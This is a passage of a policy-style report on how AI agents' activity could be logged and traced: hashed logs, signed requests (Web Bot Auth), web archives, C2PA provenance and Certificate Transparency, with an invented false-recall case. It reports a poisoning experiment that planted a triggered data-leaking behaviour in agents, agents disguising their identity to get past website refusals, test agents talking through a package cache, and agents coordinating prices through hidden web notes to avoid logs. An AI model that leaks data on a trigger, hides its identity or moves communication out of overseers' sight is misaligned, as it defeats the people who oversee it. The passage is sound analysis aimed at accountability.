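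Even a perfect code can fail to hide its owner's identity if the activity recorded under it reveals who they are. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches for researchers, with a number in place of each user's name. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. Reporters from The New York Times used these searches to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She confirmed the searches were hers. They included questions about medical problems and her dog's behaviour.

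The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that the CAT's customer codes "pose no cybersecurity or privacy risk". The AOL case suggests this is too confident. US company executives must publish many of their trades in their own company's shares. Suppose an executive reports buying 12,300 shares at $41.17 on 3 June. If only one customer code in the CAT has a matching purchase, anyone with access to the data can see what else that person traded, without asking a broker for a name.

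An operator could make such matching harder by giving each account a new code every day. But the fly book's price spiral lasted about seven weeks, so each seller would look to an investigator like about fifty different parties until whoever held the key linked the codes.

### Leaving logs with each operator

If every operator keeps its own log and investigators ask for extracts, a thief who breaks into one system gets only that system's records. An operator can also refuse an improper request or challenge it in court. Peirce asks about a similar alternative to a central database.

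This protection would hinder investigators mainly in cases they do not yet suspect. The CAT lets a regulator search the whole market for a pattern like customer C9's layering, which was split between two brokers. With separate logs, someone would first have to suspect C9 and know where to ask. Each operator might also give C9 a different code.

Requests can still be too broad. If an investigator asked a marketplace for every account that read seller A's offer on Monday, the answer would include every shopper who had looked at the book, much as a geofence warrant can cover everyone who was nearby. A better request would name seller B's price change and ask only what seller B's program had read beforehand. That would be enough to find the link to seller A's noon price without disclosing the shoppers' records.

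Keeping logs separate also does not stop an operator from misusing its own log. The component supplier in the earlier example could learn its customer's limit without anyone else collecting the data.

### Hashing the contents

An operator could also record that something happened without storing its content. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a log for agents that work across organisations. Each entry names the requesting agent, the model that acted, the tool it used and the time, and includes a hash of the request's details instead of the details themselves. The organisation signs the entries and links them in a hash chain. In real use each organisation would keep its own log, but Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation where eight organisations shared one.

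An investigator who later gets the original request from a deployer can hash it and check that the result matches the log entry. If the deployer has destroyed the original, the investigator cannot recover it from the hash. An investigator can search the log for everyone who requested a particular document only if the same document always gives the same hash. But outsiders can then work out contents by hashing their guesses. There are only a million prices from one cent to $10,000, so a computer could hash them all and find which one an agent had posted. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but investigators then need that value as well as the original.

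The log can still reveal patterns. Nguyen and Husain use it to flag any request that reads private data from two or more offices, since an agent might be combining the data to build a profile of someone. The same pattern appears in legitimate work, so their system marks these requests for review instead of blocking them.

The design hashes what the agent asked for but does not record which version the agent received, which is an important omission for indirect interaction. In the bookseller example, the log could not show which of seller A's two identical prices seller B's program read. An operator could fix this by adding a version number to each entry.

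Hashing would not protect the component buyer in any case. The supplier knows its own price at each hour, so it can work out the limit from the times of the agent's visits alone.

### Deleting reads sooner

If an operator keeps records only briefly, a thief can steal a few weeks of read records instead of several years' worth, and the operator has less to hand over when a court asks. But a court can suspend deletion, as happened to OpenAI, and investigators lose the early records of any harm that develops slowly.

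Investigators could ask the operator to preserve records of specific reads, much like the preservation orders the European court allows. This works only if someone notices the harm in time and can say which accounts or items matter. An order to preserve everything would remove the protection for everyone else.

### Recording reads only for high-risk data

An operator could leave ordinary browsing unrecorded and log reads only where a mistake or misuse would be especially harmful, as with health records. US rules already require hospitals to be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' electronic records. A doctor who opens a patient's file has little claim to anonymity, and the patient has a strong interest in knowing who looked.

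A log is easier to justify for patients' files than for library books, because it protects the person the data is about. Prices and inventories are harder because someone has to decide in advance which ones are high-risk, and nobody would have chosen the price of an out-of-print book about flies or a depot's table of free loading bays.

A marketplace could instead log only the reads made by programs that sellers have registered to set prices, and not those made by shoppers or their agents. This would record both sides of the booksellers' loop and respect the part of Cohen's argument that applies most strongly to agents. But a seller could avoid the log by using an unregistered program that looks up prices as a shopper would, and to catch that, the marketplace would have to log shoppers' reads too.

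## The web and other media that nobody operates as a whole

A marketplace operator can choose which reads to log because they all pass through its machines. On the web, one agent may write a page on one company's server, and another may learn of it through a search engine or a copy on a different site. Each company can log its own part of this exchange, but no operator sees enough to link the records.

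### A false recall in three steps

In this invented case, three agents spread an error about a kettle called the Norvik 300:

1. On Monday morning, an agent that runs a consumer news site misreads a safety notice about another model and announces a recall of the Norvik 300.
2. That afternoon, a second agent finds the recall through a search tool and writes a summary on a shopping advice site, without a link to the source.
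3. On Tuesday, a retailer's purchasing agent reads the summary and cancels an order for 2,000 kettles.

The manufacturer wants to know why it lost the order, and several companies could have part of the answer. One is the advice site's *content delivery network*, a company that keeps copies of a site's pages on its own servers and answers visitors' requests from there.

| Who holds the log | What it could contain | How it identifies the agent |
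|---|---|---|
| Host of the news site | When the recall appeared, and perhaps its text | Login at the news site |
| Search provider | When it copied the page, the second agent's query and the results | Account of the company that supplies the search tool |
| Host of the advice site | When the summary appeared, and perhaps its text | Login at the advice site |
| Content delivery network | Time of each visit to the summary | Internet address and the software's declared name |
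| Vendors of the three language models | Text each model received and produced | Customer account at each vendor |
| Manufacturer's order system | The cancellation | The retailer's account |

No identifier in the last column appears in two rows. The second agent may never have visited the news site, because a search provider can supply text from its stored copy. The news site's log would then show only an earlier visit from the search provider's crawler, the program that collects pages for it. Similarly, if the content delivery network answered the purchasing agent from its own copy, the advice site's host has no record of the visit. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest content delivery networks, describes a related problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026): a request shows a website's server which intermediary sent it, but not the user behind it.

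Signed logs from the three deployers would help only if all three had joined the same scheme, and none of them has any reason to know that the other two exist.

An investigator could trace the error by searching for the kettle's name, since few pages would announce a recall that never happened. The search would probably turn up both sites, and the dates would suggest which came first. But if ten sites had repeated the story by Tuesday, their text might not show which one the purchasing agent had read. The retailer's model vendor could determine that from its log, if it still had the log and a legal reason to disclose it.

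The last step of a purchase is the easiest to document because the order system has an operator. Payments are similar. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But agents do most of their work before that point. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that in one month of traffic seen by a security company, most agent requests went to product and search pages rather than checkouts.

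### When the page becomes training data

Suppose instead that a crawler copies the false recall into a dataset, and a company trains a language model on it. Six months later, a shopper's agent built on that model advises against the Norvik 300 without opening any pages. A log of that day's reads would contain nothing relevant, because the page was read months earlier, when the company collected its training data. Training then blended the page with billions of others.

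The company could search its training data for the recall, if it kept a copy. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for models with public training data by finding passages that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the claim from that page. To test whether the model would have given the same advice without the page, the company would have to retrain it, which is far more expensive than rerunning an agent.

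One dataset can affect many agents at once. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may vet its own agents carefully and still use a model that somebody else's data has corrupted. They cite experiments in which attackers planted a hidden behaviour by poisoning a small share of the examples used to train agents. The behaviour survived later training, and the agents leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time when attackers triggered it. The attackers designed their examples to do this, so a single web page with a mistake on it would probably do much less.

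### Nobody to issue identities or watch the whole

Reid and colleagues use the term *open environment* for a setting where agents from different organisations meet without shared rules or a central authority. They conclude that nobody has the standing to issue identities to every agent there. A company can issue them to the agents on its own platform, but nobody fills that role for a person who runs an agent on a home computer, and the agents are spread across many legal systems. They also argue that a commercial operator has no incentive to identify agents it does not control.

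The same gap affects monitoring. A marketplace's operator could map which agents influence which and look for a group that is gaining unusual power. Nobody can draw that map for the web, and Reid and colleagues say that the infrastructure for monitoring a whole population of agents does not exist. Researchers have begun developing methods to combine partial views from volunteers, but no institution has taken on running them.

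Agents are also writing more of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that, among public servers that offer tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks a tool from a public directory may therefore depend on another agent's work without either deployer knowing it.

Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as the closest model for agent identities. This non-profit issues free certificates that let websites offer encrypted connections, and it helped make encryption nearly universal. They found no similar issuer for agents and nobody with both the authority and the funding to create one. The comparison leaves out two reasons Let's Encrypt succeeded. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds, whereas an investigator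 needs to know which person or firm is responsible for an agent. Browsers also gave websites a strong reason to apply when they began labeling unencrypted sites "not secure".

The claim about incentives is too broad if it covers recognising agents as well as issuing identities to them. Lee's *The age of agents* describes a public directory in which Cloudflare lists other companies' agents and shows their traffic. Cloudflare does not control those agents, but its customers are websites that want to know which visitors to let in, so it has a commercial reason to identify agents, although only those whose suppliers cooperate.

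### Signing each request

The main technical proposal for identifying agents on the web is Web Bot Auth, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes as a way for websites to verify which service sent a request without taking the sender's word for it. It works like this:

1. The company that runs an agent creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address.
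2. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and includes the address.
3. The website, or its content delivery network, fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. The website can then log the address as the verified sender.

According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a valid signature shows that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the request. It does not show who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. The signature must cover the name of the website, but covering the particular page is optional. The signature does not cover the body of the request, where an agent would put any text it was posting, unless the agent adds a hash of that text.

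In the kettle case, a signature with only the required parts could show that a company's agent had contacted the news site, but not that the agent had written the recall. The second agent's search would leave no signed request at the news site if the search provider used its stored copy.

Signatures would also often identify the agent's supplier instead of its deployer. If the retailer rents its purchasing agent, the advice site would log the supplier's address, and an investigator would have to ask the supplier which customer was responsible. A newer feature narrows this gap. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a hashed user ID now lets a website act on one account behind an agent that many people share.

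If every website received the same code for the same user, investigators could use it to join logs across the web, but advertisers could also use it to track people. Meunier and Major advise agents not to sign information that could connect a user's activity in different settings. Their protocol also gives websites no way to share opinions about an agent, and an agent can abandon one address and start again under another.

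### How far signing has got

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth. In its announcement, *WG Action*, the IETF asked the group to consider the effects on the openness of the web and the burden on bots and websites. The group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but the central document was still a working draft on 1 September.

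Part of the delay may come from disagreement about the group's purpose. Minutes from the IETF (2025) record that several participants wanted to define the problem before discussing solutions. An agenda from July 2026 (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes to signed requests and 40 to a rival proposal. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes that proposal, which is designed to let websites admit wanted bots and limit their traffic without tying a request to a specific sender. That might satisfy websites, but it would leave investigators with even less evidence than they have now.

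Companies have started using signatures before the standard is finished. The first group that Cloudflare recognised, in August 2025, included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Google's *Changelog* dates its instructions for checking signatures to 4 May 2026, but *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that Google's agent signs only some of its requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing requests around 12 October, but only a few of them.

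A few companies could raise coverage quickly. Southern reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that a security company saw in one month. Software that people run themselves would be the hardest to cover, and it includes the agents that are hardest to trace by other means.

Websites can sometimes recognise unsigned agents from small irregularities in their requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares the technical details that six web agents send with their requests. For one agent, Browser Use, 89% of requests contained combinations that no real browser would produce. Another, Skyvern, looked much more like a person's browser. This method identifies the software but not who is running it, and developers can correct the irregularities once they know about them.

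### Why an agent might hide its name

Websites often refuse agents that identify themselves as agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name their software gave. About 21% of the sites refused the software when it identified as ChatGPT's agent but served it when it identified as the Chrome browser. Only 0.5% refused it when it identified as Firefox.

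On a smaller set of sites, the researchers compared results against a person's ordinary browser. Claiming to be Chrome eliminated 61% of the refusals that simple software met when it used an AI agent's name. A deployer that wants its agent to finish its tasks therefore has a good reason to give a false name, which then appears in the website's log. Chen and colleagues mention one vendor that has already switched to a generic browser name.

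Proof of identity can reverse this incentive. The researchers took 180 pages that were blocked when they imitated Anthropic's agent and requested them through the real agent, which connects from an internet address that Anthropic publishes. The real agent received 77% of the pages. Signatures could give the same advantage to small developers that cannot afford their own addresses.

Content delivery networks are the most centralised part of the web and the closest thing it has to an operator, since each can see visits to thousands of separate sites. Two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, handled traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. But if the news site and the advice site were picked at random from this group, the chance that both used one of these two companies would be about 24%, and the chance that both used the same one would be lower. A network that logged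 every read for investigators would also hold a large part of many people's browsing history.

### Archives as a record of writes

Web archives keep some of the history that websites discard. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of pages, and Common Crawl, another non-profit, regularly publishes copies of billions of pages for anyone to download. If the news site deleted its false recall, an archived copy could prove what the page had contained and when the crawler copied it, but not who wrote or read the page.

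An archive also records only what was on a page when its crawler visited. Suppose a crawler visits the news site once every 30 days, at a random time, and the recall stays up for six hours. The chance that the crawler records it is 6 in 720, or less than 1%. This is a serious weakness when agents can read a page and act on it within minutes.

Some sites block archives. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, 25% of sites refused requests that used the name of Common Crawl's crawler. Sites may refuse the real crawler less often, because the researchers sent their requests from an address that did not belong to Common Crawl.

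Even a copy made at the right moment may differ from what an agent received. Nearly 5% of sites served altered pages to a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT's agent. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a simpler layout, but one major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text for AI programs. It did not show this text to ordinary browsers or Google's search crawler, so an archive that visited as a browser would have missed it.

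Deployers could avoid both problems by saving a copy of each page their agents act on. The copy would be stronger evidence if the website had signed it. Meunier and Major recommend that sites sign the pages on which they publish their keys, including a hash of the contents. A website that did this for every page would give its readers receipts, as a marketplace could. But someone who deliberately publishes false recalls would have little reason to provide receipts.

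### A signed history inside the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, has a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. When a camera or editing program that follows the standard saves a photo, it adds a description of how it made the file, a hash of the contents and a signature. If an editor later combines the photo with another, the new file's history can list both originals as "ingredients".

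An ingredient works like a reads-from link attached to the content, so nobody needs to run a central log. It is also better evidence of use, because it records that the new file incorporates the old one. If the second agent's summary had listed the recall page as an ingredient, the manufacturer could have traced the error to the news site in minutes.

But the second agent's software would have had to include that information voluntarily, and signing the recall page would not have made the recall true. The history is also easy to lose. The standard began with images, video and audio, and a program that copies only the words from a page will usually leave the history behind. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with this kind of history to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the description.

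### Certificate Transparency

The web has one shared record that nearly everyone has to use. Before a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to that site. Many authorities can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for google.com, and attackers used it for weeks to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have noticed the false one.

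Engineers at Google then developed Certificate Transparency, which works as follows:

1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The website presents these promises along with its certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it does not come with enough of them.
5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

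Each log is append-only, and outsiders can catch an operator that breaks this rule. The log hashes every certificate, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Any change to an old entry would change that fingerprint. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the log without downloading all of it. For a log with a billion entries, the check needs only about 30 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could still show different versions to different people, so outsiders need to compare the fingerprints they receive.

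These techniques make the logs trustworthy, but certificate authorities had to use the logs only because browsers required it. Google's Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates in 2018, and Apple followed later that year. If an authority had refused, its certificates would not have worked for most visitors. A few browser makers could therefore impose a shared record on a system that none of them ran.

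In September 2015, Google found in Certificate Transparency logs that the certificate authority Symantec had mistakenly issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google soon required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. Like the Consolidated Audit Trail, though, the logs cover only writes, so they show which certificates exist but not whose browsers relied on them.

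### Blockchains

A public blockchain such as Bitcoin is a ledger that thousands of computers each hold in full. It records every payment under the pseudonymous addresses of the sender and receiver. Each payment also refers to the earlier payments that supplied its coins, so the ledger contains something like a reads-from link for every coin.

These links can be useful years later. In 2016 a thief took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. US investigators followed the coins through thousands of transactions, and in 2022 they recovered about 94,000 and arrested a couple in New York. The ledger alone did not identify the people involved, so investigators also needed account records from other exchanges and files from a cloud storage service, all of which had operators.

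Reading a blockchain leaves no trace on it, because anyone can download a copy and read it privately. Blockchains that run programs, such as Ethereum, are a partial exception, because anyone can rerun a past transaction and see which stored data the program used. Rerunning works because every computer has to get the same result. But if a trading agent studies prices on its own machine and then sends an order, the blockchain records only the order.

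Both systems can refuse an unrecorded write, and the web cannot:

| | Certificate Transparency | Public blockchain | Ordinary web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to an unrecorded write | Browsers reject the certificate | The payment does not take effect | People and agents can read it as usual |
| What the record has to hold | Certificates in a standard format | Transactions in a standard format | Text, images and anything else, some of it private |
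| Who pays | Companies that run logs | Senders, through fees | Nobody has agreed to |
| Record of reads | None | None | Scattered across many companies |

Volume is also an obstacle. Bitcoin can handle roughly seven payments a second, while the hypothetical marketplace in the discussion of costs alone made 10,000 writes a second. Faster blockchains exist, but a permanent public copy of every web page would also preserve private information and libel that courts had ordered removed.

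A narrower version could work for particular kinds of information. The companies behind the most popular agents could do what browser makers did for certificates. If safety regulators had kept a public log of genuine recalls, and those companies had built their agents to ignore any recall not in it, the retailer's agent would have kept its order and investigators would have had nothing to explain. The same approach could suit many kinds of official notices, but not rumours, reviews or prices, because nobody could say in advance which of those belong in the log.

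### Moving to places without logs

If marketplaces and platforms had to log reads and writes, some activity might move to the open web, where nobody has to keep such logs. A rule that applies to every competing operator keeps users from switching to one that records less, but it cannot reach a medium that has no operator. For example, two agents that wanted to coordinate prices could leave each other notes on an obscure web page while still selling on the marketplace.

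Nobody has been able to measure this effect, because there is no general duty yet to log agents' reads and writes. The test agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion found a way to communicate through a package cache, which is some evidence that agents can make the move. Nothing suggests that they chose the cache to escape a log.

Cases involving people show that pressure on one operator can make investigators' work harder. In 2018 US authorities shut down Backpage, a classified ads site that carried many ads for sex. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the market had spread across many sites, some of them abroad. Police had known Backpage well, and the company had generally answered their legal requests, whereas evidence from the foreign sites was harder to get. But a shutdown forces all users to move, and a logging duty would probably drive away far fewer of them.

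Moving off a platform also has drawbacks. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted them, and found that both posted much less and attracted fewer newcomers. Booksellers who left Amazon would face a similar loss, but agents that only need a place to exchange information would not.

If a government introduced a logging duty, researchers could look for a change in the traffic figures that Cloudflare publishes for the agents it recognises. Those figures would exclude any agent that stopped signing its requests when it moved.
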